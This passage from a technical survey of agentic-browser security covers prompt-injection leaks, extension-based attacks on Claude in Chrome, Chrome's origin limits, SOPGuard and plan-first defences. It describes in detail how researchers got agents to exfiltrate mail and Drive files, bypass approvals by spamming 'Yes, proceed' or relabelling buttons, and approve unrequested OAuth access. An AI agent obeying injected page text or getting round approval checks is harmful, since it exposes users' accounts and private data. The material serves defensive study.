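The same researchers also found leaks without an attacker. They placed a private page in a frame on a public page and asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise everything and write the summary into a text box. BrowserOS wrote the private data into the box every time. The request made this almost inevitable, but a user might well make such a request without noticing the frame. When the two pages were in separate places and neither contained an injection, the researchers saw no leaks.

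Anthropic has since strengthened its extension. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes further training against injections, along with probes and an action classifier like those in the company's browser test. The extension still works across tabs with the user's existing logins. Administrators of company accounts can restrict it more firmly by limiting it to approved domains.

The extension also blocks some categories of site, including banks, so the mailbox is the more realistic target in the example. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) describes PleaseFix, an attack that researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in August. A request to summarise an inbox led Claude in Chrome to leak the user's Gmail and share her Google Drive, and the attacker took control of her Slack account. Borah works for a company that sells security for agents.

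### Trust zones and older web flaws

Trail of Bits reached a similar diagnosis in January 2026 from its own attacks on several agentic browsers. It divides the system into four trust zones, which are areas that should exchange data only under control:

- the chat context, which includes the conversation and the agent's local software
- third-party servers, mainly those that run the language model
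- browsing origins, meaning each site where the user has private data
- the external network, which includes attackers' sites and files

The company then names four ways in which data can wrongly cross between zones.

| Violation | What crosses | In the water-filter errand |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted content enters the chat context | The agent reads the poisoned review |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a site enters the chat context | The agent reads the user's mail |
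| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat context changes something on a site where the user has data | The agent logs her in to an attacker's account |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context leaves in an outside request | The agent opens an address containing the code from her mail |

INJECTION alone can make the agent misinform the user. In one test, the agent said that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. INJECTION combined with CTX_OUT can leak anything in the chat. Adding CTX_IN lets the attacker collect data from any site where the user is logged in, because the agents that Trail of Bits tested automatically reused the user's cookies.

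An agent that is allowed to open web addresses can send out stolen text without a form by putting the text in the address. Whoever runs the server at that address receives it. Restricting the agent to approved sites did not always prevent this. Trail of Bits had the agent request invented subdomains of an approved site, with the stolen data as part of the name, so anyone able to observe the unencrypted lookup could read it.

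Trail of Bits compares these attacks to two older flaws. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into another site's page, where it runs with that site's authority. In the reflected kind, the script usually arrives in a link that the victim opens. In the persistent kind, the site stores the script and sends it to other visitors. An injected instruction affects an agent much as the script affects a browser. Trail of Bits reproduced the persistent kind by sending a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of her messages, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other conversations for the attacker. It could send them back through Instagram's own chat, in which case the data never left the origin.

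These attacks also resemble cross-site request forgery (CSRF), because a hostile page prompts the agent to send a request that carries the user's cookie. One attack resembled a known variant, login CSRF, which logs the victim in to the attacker's account. A user asked an agent to summarise a page, and the agent opened a link on it that logged in to the attacker's account. The user could then have entered private information there, believing the account was her own.

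The likeness is useful for predicting attacks but less useful for choosing defences, because a language model separates text from instructions less reliably than a browser separates text from code. Trail of Bits did not name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so outsiders cannot check whether the vendors have fixed the flaws.

### Entry through another extension

Other software in the browser can also give the agent instructions. The security company LayerX found a flaw in Claude for Chrome that allowed this and reported it to Anthropic on 27 April 2026. The flaw became known as ClaudeBleed when LayerX disclosed it in May.

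Claude for Chrome accepted commands from claude.ai, Anthropic's own website. It checked that a message came from that origin, but not which script had sent it. Browser extensions can insert scripts into the pages a user visits, and a script that runs as part of a page has the page's origin. LayerX wrote an extension that declared no permissions, ran a script on claude.ai and sent Claude arbitrary instructions. Claude then acted in the user's logged-in sessions, another case of the confused deputy.

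Claude asked for approval before sensitive actions, but LayerX's script could send "Yes, proceed" repeatedly until Claude went ahead. The researchers got around some remaining refusals by changing the page Claude was viewing. They renamed a "Share" button "Request feedback", and Claude pressed it. In their demonstrations, Claude shared a private file from Google Drive, sent email and copied code from a private repository.

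Anthropic replied that it already knew of the problem and would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that part but added approval steps that another script could not click. LayerX bypassed them by starting Claude in the mode where it acts without asking for approval.

Anthropic also replaced free-form instructions with nine fixed tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that this limited what other extensions could request but did not stop them from making requests. Three of the tasks read the user's mail, latest document or calendar. A script could start them by faking a click on claude.ai, because Claude's extension did not check the browser's record of whether the click was real.

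The Hacker News (2026) confirmed this by examining version 1.0.80, released on 7 July. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran immediately.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has fully closed the route. Borah wrote in September that the bug was closed, but the only fix he names is version 1.0.70, which came out before the July findings. In July, manual approval protected default users, but Anthropic now lets its classifier approve actions automatically unless the user turns this off. If a faked click can still start a task, the classifier may be little help, because it compares actions with what the user asked for, and the faked task could pass for the user's request.

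The attack requires the user to install a malicious extension, or an attacker to take over one she already has, which is harder than getting her agent to read a web page. A separate flaw, ShadowPrompt, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.41, required no malicious or compromised extension. According to Borah, it combined cross-site scripting on a subdomain of claude.ai with the trust Claude's extension placed in all such subdomains, letting any website send Claude instructions as if the user had typed them.

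### Separating the agent from the user's sessions

The user can avoid much of this risk by giving the agent a browser that is not logged in to her mail or bank. There are three common ways to do so.

| Arrangement | What the agent cannot reach | Cost to the user | Transfers that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate profile, logged in to the shop and storage only | Her mail and bank sessions | Logging in again, and helping when a task needs her mail | Between shop and storage, and from the chat to any site |
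| Logged-out session | All of her accounts | No saved address, order history or access to her storage | From the chat to any site |
| Remote browser | Sessions and files on her own computer | Entering logins on the provider's machine | Between any accounts she opens there, and from all of them to the provider |

A browser profile has its own cookies, history and extensions. If the agent runs in a profile logged in only to a shop and a storage service, an injected instruction to open the user's mail leads to a login page. A malicious extension in the user's everyday profile also has no access to the agent. The separation fails if the user logs in to everything in the agent's profile, or if the browser fills in saved passwords there.

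Even a browser profile logged in only to the two accounts a task needs leaves a path between them. To save a shop receipt to a storage service, the agent has to read the shop's site and write to the storage service. An attacker could put instructions in a review on the shop's site that make the agent open another stored document and paste it into the shop's question box. Using the profile for one task at a time reduces the number of accounts at risk, but this task still exposes both.

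A logged-out session suits research better than purchases. The agent can compare filters and prices without an account, but to order as a guest it needs the user's address and card details, which enter its context and can leak from there. In the Washington tests, Atlas let the user choose whether Agent Mode was logged in, whereas Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes that extension as logged in by default.

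A remote browser adds no protection between sites if the user logs in to the same accounts there, but it does limit other damage. Trail of Bits warns that many agentic browsers are weeks or months behind on security updates, so a malicious page may be able to take over the browser itself. If the browser runs on a remote machine, a takeover would not expose the files on the user's computer.

Trail of Bits recommends isolating the agent's browsing as a short-term measure because it keeps private data out of the chat and stops the agent from changing the user's accounts. It acknowledges that isolation removes much of the convenience that makes these products attractive. Isolation also leaves INJECTION and CTX_OUT in place, so anything the user types or attaches in the chat is still exposed.

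Chat memory can also undo some of the separation. All the products in the Washington study required an account with the AI provider, and most saved conversations to it. If the agent in the new profile uses the same account, it may recall details from mail it summarised for her last week. A separate AI account, or one with memory turned off, would prevent this, but the agent would also forget which filter fits her jug.

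For this errand, the user could give the agent a browser profile logged in only to the shop and upload the receipt to her storage herself. That closes the remaining path between her two accounts and takes her about a minute. When an errand involves many sites, doing every transfer by hand would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so the browser needs to control which sites the agent reads from and writes to. Chrome's origin sets and the proposed same-origin policies for agents attempt to do this.

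## Limits that the browser enforces on the agent

A browser that limits its agent to the sites a task needs must first determine which sites those are, and the user's request seldom lists them. On the water-filter errand, the agent may need to visit the jug manufacturer's site, as well as the shop and the storage service, to find out which filter fits the user's jug.

Chrome tries to work out the limits on its agent separately for each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the agent's security design.

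### Chrome's checks, step by step

On the water-filter errand, the design works like this:

1. The planner, a Gemini model, receives the user's request and the current page and proposes the next action, such as opening the jug maker's site.
2. A gating function decides whether that site's origin is relevant to the task. On a read-only origin, the agent may read pages. On a read-writable origin, it may also click and type. The shop and the storage service have to be read-writable, but the maker's site can be read-only.
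3. Chrome withholds content from all other origins. If the shop's page has an advertisement in a frame from an unrelated origin, the planner never receives it.
4. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives metadata about the action instead of the page and can only approve or reject. After a rejection the planner tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand the task back to the user.
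5. While the planner works, a classifier examines each page for injected instructions and can stop actions based on them.
6. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to pause before a purchase or a message.

Some of these checks are deterministic, meaning that they follow a fixed rule that persuasive text cannot change. Others depend on a model's judgement.

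| Part of the design | What makes the decision | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | A model that reads web pages | An injected instruction misleads it |
| Admission of a new site to the origin sets | A model that receives no untrusted page content | It judges an unrelated site relevant |
| Enforcement of the origin sets | Browser code | The sets are too wide, or the code has a bug |
| User Alignment Critic | A model that receives only metadata | A harmful action looks like part of the task |
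| Limit on web addresses that the model writes | A fixed rule that allows only known, public addresses | A known address is itself harmful |
| Injection classifier | A model | It misses an attack or flags a harmless page |
| Confirmation before sensitive sites | A fixed list | The site is not on the list |
| Confirmation before purchases and messages | Partly a model | It does not recognise the step as sensitive |

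The origin sets combine both kinds of check, since a model decides which sites to admit and browser code enforces that decision. As long as the user's mail site is outside the sets, no text on a page can make Chrome pass her inbox to the planner.

An attacker would therefore try to get the mail service admitted. A malicious review cannot influence the gating function directly, because the function receives no untrusted page content. However, the planner proposes new sites and has read the review, which might mislead it into proposing to open her mail to fetch a discount code. The proposal could look relevant because shops send codes by email.

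The critic could make a similar mistake. Parker does not list the metadata the critic receives, but it may include button labels, which the site chooses. LayerX got past some of Claude's refusals by renaming a "Share" button. Some harmful choices also look normal in the metadata. For example, adding a filter to the basket serves the user's goal whether the agent picked it because of an honest review or a fake one.

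It is hard to judge how much the injection classifier adds. Parker describes automated attacks that Google uses to test Chrome's defences, but gives no success rates. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors from other developers on pages with and without injections, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the malicious pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones, depending on the type of site. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the malicious pages. Chrome's classifier may be better, but these results are a good reason not to rely on a classifier alone.

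### Counting the flows that remain

Suppose the user is logged in to 20 sites, including the jug maker's, and each has its own origin. An unrestricted agent can read from any of them and write to any of the other 19, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 directed flows, counting mail to shop and shop to mail separately.

If a task has *r* readable origins and *w* of them are also writable, there are *r* × *w* ways to pair a source with a destination. Of these, *w* pair an origin with itself, which leaves *r* × *w* − *w* flows. In the errand, all three sites are readable, and the shop and the storage service are also writable, so there are 3 × 2 − 2 = 4 flows, about 1% of the original number.

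| Remaining flow | Use on the errand | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Shop to storage | Saving the receipt | A poisoned review gets the agent to save a file containing instructions, which the agent reads on a later task |
| Storage to shop | None | The agent pastes a private document into the shop's public question box |
| Jug maker to shop | Finding the right filter | False information leads the agent to order the wrong filter |
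| Jug maker to storage | None | The agent saves a fake support number beside the receipt |

The errand needs only two of the four flows, but Chrome's sets cannot allow just those two, because data from any readable origin may go to any writable one. The 1% figure is also a poor measure of the remaining risk, since one leaked document could do more harm than hundreds of flows that nobody exploits.

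The count leaves out harm within a single site. An agent that can write to the storage service could delete the user's files or share a folder publicly without moving anything between sites. The count also leaves out leaks through web addresses, which can send stolen text even to a site that the agent can only read. Chrome's rule on addresses should stop these leaks, because an address containing the user's private text would not be known and public.

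The first version of Chrome's system was simpler than this design and, according to Parker, tracked only the read-writable set. If Chrome puts every site the agent uses into that set, the errand has 3 × 2 = 6 flows. If Chrome limits writing to two sites but does not limit reading, the errand has 20 × 2 − 2 = 38 flows.

Google launched the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). At about that time, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini could read frames from other origins. This suggests that the limits on reading were not fully in place, although the finding may not apply to auto browse if they tested only ordinary chat.

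In April, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that the team was tuning the protections based on real-world use. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again described limiting the agent to relevant origins, but did not mention separate sets for reading and writing. It is therefore unclear whether four, six or 38 is closest to the current product. Berschadski also describes new controls for companies. Employers can apply their data-leak rules to employees' agents, and the browser history marks pages that the agent opened in the background.

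### Outer and inner limits

At the W3C session on agentic browsing, a participant answered the question about modestly inflated prices by proposing two layers of protection. A deterministic "outer envelope" would fix which sites the agent can act on for a given request. It could also control where the agent may paste data or autofill passwords and card details. The participant expected this layer to remove "a major chunk of the attack surface". An "inner envelope" would cover the actions that are still allowed. Defences in the model might be enough for many of these, but the participant also hoped for firmer ones, such as direct connections between agents and websites.

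The questioner objected that an attacker can still get the agent to do anything plausible within these limits, and that because many people use the same agent, a sales trick that works on it becomes a business opportunity. The other participant agreed but considered this a different problem, since a shop that persuades an agent to buy a more expensive sweater is less frightening than one that can read the user's email.

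The outer limit reduces the worst that can happen to each user, but it doesn't remove the shop's incentive to overcharge. If the shop gets the agent to pay $39 for a water filter that costs $25 elsewhere, the user loses $14, far less than she could lose through her bank. But a shop that does this to 1,000 customers takes an extra $14,000.

Another participant suggested that the user grant access at the start of a task, for example to her mail, and that the agent be logged out of everything else. The user, rather than a model, would then decide which sites are relevant. But she would have to decide before the agent has found out what the task involves, and she might grant too much access to avoid being asked again.

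Another suggestion was to track where information came from, so that a site could refuse text from Reddit, for example. Johann Hofmann, who co-chaired the session, liked the idea but thought it might work in reverse, with a site stating where its own data must not go.

### Labels that follow the data

Trail of Bits recommended in January 2026 that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents. Wang and colleagues have built one such extension, SOPGuard, and added it to BrowserOS. Chrome's sets limit the sites an agent can use, whereas SOPGuard tracks the data the agent has read and checks that data when the agent writes.

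When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database and labels it with the page's origin. If the agent produces new text from what it has read, such as a summary, the new text receives the labels of everything that went into it. For a text *x* that the agent derived from items 1 to *n*, the set of labels is

O(*x*) = O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ Oₙ

Before the agent writes *x* on a page, SOPGuard checks whether O(*x*) contains any origin other than that page's own. If it does, SOPGuard stops the action and prompts the user to approve or deny it.

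On the errand, the receipt has the shop's label, so saving it to the storage service triggers a prompt. So does typing the filter's model number, which came from the jug maker's site, into the shop's search box. Both transfers are legitimate, but SOPGuard cannot detect that. If the agent tried to paste one of the user's stored documents into the shop's question box, she would get a prompt for that too.

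It is difficult to work out which earlier items went into a new text, so SOPGuard asks the agent's own model which ones it used. Labelling everything the agent writes with every origin it has visited would be safe, but after one visit to the maker's site, even text that the agent copied from the shop into the shop's own form would need approval.

Wang and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of human annotators by dividing the number of labels the two sets shared by the total number of distinct labels across both. A score of 1 means a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 on data from two to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower. The most dangerous error is one that makes outside text appear local. If the model labels a private document as the shop's own text, no prompt appears. The comparison of labels is deterministic, but the labels come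 from the same model that an attacker is trying to mislead.

The study's tests of Atlas and Comet were small because the researchers had to run them by hand. They could automate the tests of BrowserOS and two older open-source agents, which let them run each pairing of sites 100 times and use an automated attacker that kept refining its injections. BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4 without SOPGuard, leaked banking data to an imitation Reddit page in 27% of runs with hand-written injections and 65% with refined ones.

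With SOPGuard, the leak rate fell to zero in the main tests. Attacks that also tried to corrupt the labels raised the rate slightly, and the automated attacker needed many more tries. The study does not count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the zero rate shows that SOPGuard interrupted the leaks but not that users would have refused them.

BrowserOS completed almost as many tasks with SOPGuard as without it. Wang and colleagues compared the two setups on four benchmarks, using three models and five runs of each combination. The largest drop in score was 0.8 percentage points, from 22.0% to 21.2%, and some scores rose slightly. None of the differences was statistically significant. Tasks took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer with SOPGuard. BrowserOS failed many of the tasks on three of the benchmarks even without SOPGuard, so a loss would be harder to detect there, but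 a large one would probably have appeared.

SOPGuard checks text that the agent types. It would not stop an agent from clicking "Share publicly" on the storage site, because the click carries no text from another origin. It also does not catch leaks within one site, such as the exposed recovery address in the *SPIDES* example. A browser could combine SOPGuard with origin sets, so that the agent could reach only a few sites and would still need approval to move data between them.

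### Planning before reading

SOPGuard checks data after the agent has read a page, and by then the page may already have changed the agent's plan. CaMeL, a design Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has the agent plan before it reads anything an attacker could have written. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to split the work between two models.

As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan and calls the tools. For the water filter, the plan might be:

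1. Search the shop for filters under $40.
2. Ask the quarantined model which one fits the jug, and accept only a product number as the answer.
3. Order that product if it costs less than $40.
4. Save the receipt to the user's storage.

A poisoned review can affect the answer in step 2, but it cannot make the agent open the user's mail, because the plan has no such step.

A fixed plan does not protect the values that pass through it, so CaMeL also labels each value with its source and checks a policy before each tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which an agent sends an email to an address that the quarantined model found in an untrusted message. The address is labelled as untrusted, but the policy requires only the subject and body to be trusted, so the email is sent. An attacker may therefore be able to choose who receives the email, though not what it contains.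 The protection depends on what the policy covers, and a policy for bank transfers would need to cover the payee.

Planning ahead is harder on web pages. A tool for sending email has a name and fixed inputs, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, so a planner that cannot look at the page does not know where to click. Researchers proposed at least three ways to address this in 2026.

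*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that writes a plan for every situation it can foresee. The plan might include a step that closes a cookie notice if there is one and otherwise continues. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers the questions in the plan. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL on tasks with ready-made tools.

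Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, show the agent the page but replace the parts that outsiders could have written, such as reviews, comments and advertisements, with labelled placeholders. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a hidden part, but the answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. For example, if the agent asks whether a review says a filter fits, the answer may be wrong but cannot contain an instruction.

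This masking depends on correct labels and an honest site owner. For GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, the researchers needed only 15 to 30 selectors (rules that pick out parts of a page) per site to cover the untrusted content. OpenAI already asks site owners to add accessibility labels that help Atlas use their pages, and Nikolić and colleagues suggest that owners could similarly add trust labels. A language model can also infer the labels from a page's structure, but then the guarantee depends on the model labelling everything correctly.

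The remaining approach replaces clicks with named operations. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues that agents should write a complete program before reading any web content. It finds that this would work for every task in WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, and that 81% of the tasks would not need a language model while the program runs.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, an agent of this kind. Its planner receives a list of operations for a site, writes a program that uses them and tests it on invented responses. A separate program then runs it on the real site. If the planner's program fails, Baya can revise it up to three times, but the planner receives only error messages that contain no website content, because a message that quoted a review, for example, could carry an injection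 back to the planner.

| Design | Tasks completed with the defence | Tasks completed without it | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | 28% in one attempt, 57% in at least one of five | 100%, because the test used 109 computer tasks that Claude had already completed | Fake cookie notices and altered images |
| Nikolić and colleagues | About the same as without it, on ten purpose-built websites | About the same as with it | None of the WASP attacks, which the researchers had strengthened |
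| Chow and colleagues | 77.8% of 581 tasks, averaged over three models | 66.7% with the same operations, 55.1% with a browser only | None of 84 WASP attack cases |

The 57% in the first row applies only if someone can pick out the successful attempt, so 28% is closer to what a user would experience. Foerster and colleagues also report a 19% improvement for a small open-source model, but they compare three attempts with the defence to what appears to be one attempt without it. With a single attempt, the score drops from 24.4% to about 22%.

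Nikolić and colleagues' masking raised the median cost of a task by 5% to 84%. Baya averaged 327 seconds and $0.70 per task, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for an ordinary agent with access to the same operations. When Chow and colleagues tested both defences on GitLab, Baya completed 92.9% of the tasks and masking completed 75.3%. However, Chow and colleagues developed Baya themselves, and they compared the two defences on only one site.

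Baya's strong results also depend on preparation. The researchers wrote its operations by hand for four sites. The forum's own API had only 16 operations, enough for about a third of the tasks, so they added the rest. They also left out tasks with vague requests, which are harder to plan in advance. Even so, the ordinary agent did better in some cases. Reordering a product takes one click on the shop's page, but Baya had to find the order, create a basket and enter the delivery and billing details through separate operations.

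The security comparison is limited evidence that Baya resists injection, because the WASP attacks it used rarely reached their final goal. They did so in only one of the twelve combinations of agent, model and site, at a rate of 5.6%. The higher success rates that Chow and colleagues report for the two ordinary agents, 16.2% and 25.5%, count attacks that influenced an intermediate step. A better reason to expect Baya to resist injection is that web content cannot add new operations to its program. In 98.2% of runs, no language model received any of the retrieved content.

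An attacker can still influence choices that the plan leaves open, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An agent that plans first could therefore still pay $39 for the $25 filter. In one of the attacks they tested, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model check, but some attacks got past both defences. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, has the same limitation. Chow and colleagues leave this kind of manipulation out of scope and give the example of a seller who tricks an agent into buying a counterfeit.

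Planning first also rules out some useful tasks. If the user asks her agent to read an email from her boss and do what it says, the agent can't plan the steps until it has read the email. Chow and colleagues suggest that the agent ask the user for new instructions when a task goes beyond its plan.

### Limits in other products

Google says CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's critic, but Chrome's planner still reads each page before it chooses an action. This lets the agent handle tasks that nobody could plan in advance. It also means an injected action goes ahead if it stays within the origin sets and passes the other checks.

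Other vendors limit different things. The entries for Atlas and Firefox below come from Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests in early 2026, so the current versions may differ.

| Product | Main limit | Who or what sets it | Effect on the errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's auto browse | Origins that the agent can use for a task | A model, with browser code as the enforcer | The agent can complete it within a few sites |
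| Claude in Chrome | Blocked categories of site, and approved domains for company accounts | Anthropic and company administrators | The bank is out of reach, but mail may not be |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Whether the agent is logged in | The user | If logged out, the agent cannot save the receipt |
| Firefox AI Mode | The agent receives page text but cannot click or type | The browser's design | The agent can describe filters but not order one |

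A company's list of approved domains is firmer than Chrome's sets in one respect, because no model decides what goes on it. But the list doesn't change from task to task. If an employee is logged in to 20 approved sites, the agent could carry data from any of them to any other during every task. That makes 380 possible flows, and Anthropic's probes and classifier have to catch the harmful ones.

Chrome's approach is more flexible than Atlas's logged-out mode because it can allow some accounts and exclude others, but it relies on a model to choose which. Chrome asks the user about the steps it treats as most sensitive. SOPGuard asks about every transfer between origins that it detects, so its protection depends on how carefully the user reads the prompts.

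## What a click or an approval proves when an agent makes it

A prompt protects the user only if she answers it herself. Websites and browsers have several ways to check that a person is acting, but most of them predate agents that can operate a page.

### User activation

Browsers withhold some features from a page until the user has interacted with it. WHATWG's *User interaction*, a chapter of the HTML standard that the browser makers maintain together, calls such interaction user activation. The requirement is meant to stop pages from annoying people, for example by opening pop-ups or making a phone vibrate. Activation can also let a page write to the clipboard or ask for a file to upload.

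A page cannot activate itself. The browser marks each input event as trusted or untrusted. If one of the page's scripts calls a button's click function, the button responds, but the browser marks the click as untrusted and the page gains no activation. Pressing a key or a mouse button activates the page. MDN's *Sticky activation* explains that moving the mouse or turning its wheel does not, because people often do so without meaning to interact with the page.

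The standard's main kinds of activation are sticky and transient. Sticky activation records that the user has interacted with the page at least once. Transient activation lasts a few seconds at most, and some features use it up, so one click cannot open a series of pop-ups. Chrome's limit is five seconds, according to text/plain's *Browser Basics User Gestures* (2020), a blog post that its author last checked against Chrome in June 2025.

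According to the same post, user activation is one of the weakest protections against abuse, because sites can trick people into giving it. For example, a hostile page might prompt a visitor to hold down the Enter key, then open another site in a pop-up, where the key press confirms a transaction.

Whether an agent's click counts as user activation depends on how the software makes it. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes how agents can click from inside the browser or through an automation framework. A browser test in Mozilla's source code makes an automated click and expects the page to have both sticky and transient activation afterwards. An agent that clicks this way unlocks the same features as a user who clicks.

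Activation from an agent's click still shows that the page's own script did not make the click. However, WHATWG keeps the time limit on activation short so that the user can connect her click with what the page does next, and she may not be watching while the agent works. To get activation, a page can also prompt the agent to press "Continue".

### Other checks for a person

| Check | Can an agent pass it? | What it still shows |
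|---|---|---|
| Browser permission prompt | Not by clicking on the page, because the browser draws the prompt outside it, but perhaps if the agent controls the whole screen | Someone allowed the site to use the device, possibly long before the task |
| Order button | Yes | The order came through the shop's own page, in the user's session |
| OAuth consent screen | Yes, if the user is logged in and the service requires nothing more | A logged-in browser submitted the approval |
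| CAPTCHA | Often | Someone or something solved the puzzle |
| Passkey with user presence | Not if the device needs a physical touch | Someone confirmed one sign-in |
| Passkey with user verification | Not if the device checks a fingerprint, a face or a PIN that the agent lacks | Someone able to unlock the device confirmed one sign-in |

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to separate people from programs, such as picking out the pictures with traffic lights. Models that interpret images solve many of these puzzles, and an agent can hand the rest to the user. Even if she solves one herself, that is no evidence that she wants the filter in the basket.

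Passkeys come closest to proving that a person was present. A passkey is a secret key that a phone, computer, security key or password manager holds for one site. When the user signs in, the site sends a random value, and the device signs it together with the site's identity and two flags. The user-presence flag means someone confirmed the sign-in, for example by touching a security key. The user-verification flag means the device also checked a PIN, fingerprint or face. An agent can start the sign-in, but it can't physically touch the sensor.

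The flags are only as reliable as the device or program that sets them. Browsers offer developers a virtual authenticator for testing, which can set both flags without a person. An agent that controls such a program could sign in with any passkey stored in it.

A genuine touch also covers only one sign-in, and the agent can then work in the open session until it expires. A bank could require the passkey again before each transfer, but an ordinary passkey prompt shows the site and not the payee. Signed purchase approvals add the payment details.

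### Agents on consent screens

Hossen tested whether text on a page could lead an agent to approve access that its user never requested. A web server on a local machine imitated several sites, each with its own origin. The agents ran on the open-source framework browser-use, with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5.

In one scenario, the user asked the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page presented an access request as an unfinished step that was holding up the work. It linked to a consent screen where an app called Billing Export Helper requested access to the user's billing account. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any outstanding setup tasks in a guide. The guide supplied an outside address to which the service should send the account's future billing events (a webhook).

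Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs, giving 53 approvals and registering 20 webhooks. The consent screen displayed a scope identifier containing the word "privileged" every time. In ten runs it also included an instruction to review the request before approving, but the agents still approved it. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, none of 92 runs led to an approval or registration. However, the page in most of those runs had no link to the consent screen, so they provide little evidence of what an agent would do if it found one.

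The wording of the note mattered. On a different version of the pages, with a less direct note in small print, Haiku 4.5 approved access in four of ten runs and the older GPT-5.4 in none.

Hossen then instructed Haiku 4.5 to treat page text as untrusted and to approve access only if the user's task required it. The agent still approved the request in 7 of 10 runs. On pages with clearer labels and standard OAuth wording, it did so in 1 of 10. These samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the first result is about 35% to 93%. But even a 35% failure rate would be too high for a safeguard on account access.

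A check by the service worked better. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the task authorises, such as letting a named app access a named account. It rejects any approval not on the list. In all 70 attack runs with this check, the agent sent the request and the service rejected it. The action went through in all 73 runs where the task named it.

The 70 rejections were certain in advance because the attack tasks authorised nothing, so the list was empty. A harder test used a task that named the right app but a different account from the one on the consent screen. Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs.

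The attack could still succeed after the service blocked it. In 49 of the 53 consent runs that the service blocked, the agent's final answer listed approving the request as a next step. A user who trusted that answer might approve the request herself.

The site was synthetic. It had no login and did not require reauthentication before approval, though a real service might. The main tests covered two models and one framework, with one note per scenario and five to ten runs for most combinations. The results show that the attack can work reliably, but not how often it would succeed against current products.

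The defence also needs things that the test server had and most real services lack. The service must know that an agent is operating the session, and it must receive the list through a channel that web pages cannot influence. Someone or something must also write the list. Hossen's software recognised only two fixed forms of request, and a request such as "buy a filter and save the receipt" names no app. If saving the receipt required a receipt-filing app, the service would refuse the connection until the user named that app.

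### Handing control back

Some products return certain steps to the user. In Chrome's auto browse, the user may have to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account herself, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. For other steps, such as submitting a form, changing her data or scheduling an event, the agent aims to ask for confirmation before acting. A user who takes over clicks the order button herself, but if she only confirms, the agent clicks it and the shop has to trust that somebody asked her.

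Google warns that the agent may complete a purchase without the user's permission, or ask the user to take over a step it could have done itself. In Gemini Agent, another Google product, the user takes control of the browser to enter passwords and card details. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* advises against scheduling sensitive tasks, because the agent may run while the user is offline and unable to stop it.

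According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, Claude in Chrome lets the user choose between manual approval, automatic approval and no approval, and some websites require the user's approval for every action.

### How people answer prompts

A participant in the W3C session on agentic browsing called confirmation fatigue the biggest problem with keeping a person in the loop. The most detailed measurements come from a coding agent, Claude Code, which asks developers to approve commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. That figure alone does not show that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

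In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a user whose bank account is at stake. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with the automatic check, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Even so, the testers missed so many dangerous commands that routine approval looks like a poor main defence.

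Other prompts received more attention. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. A rejection may only mean that the user prefers a different approach, but it suggests that she has considered the plan.

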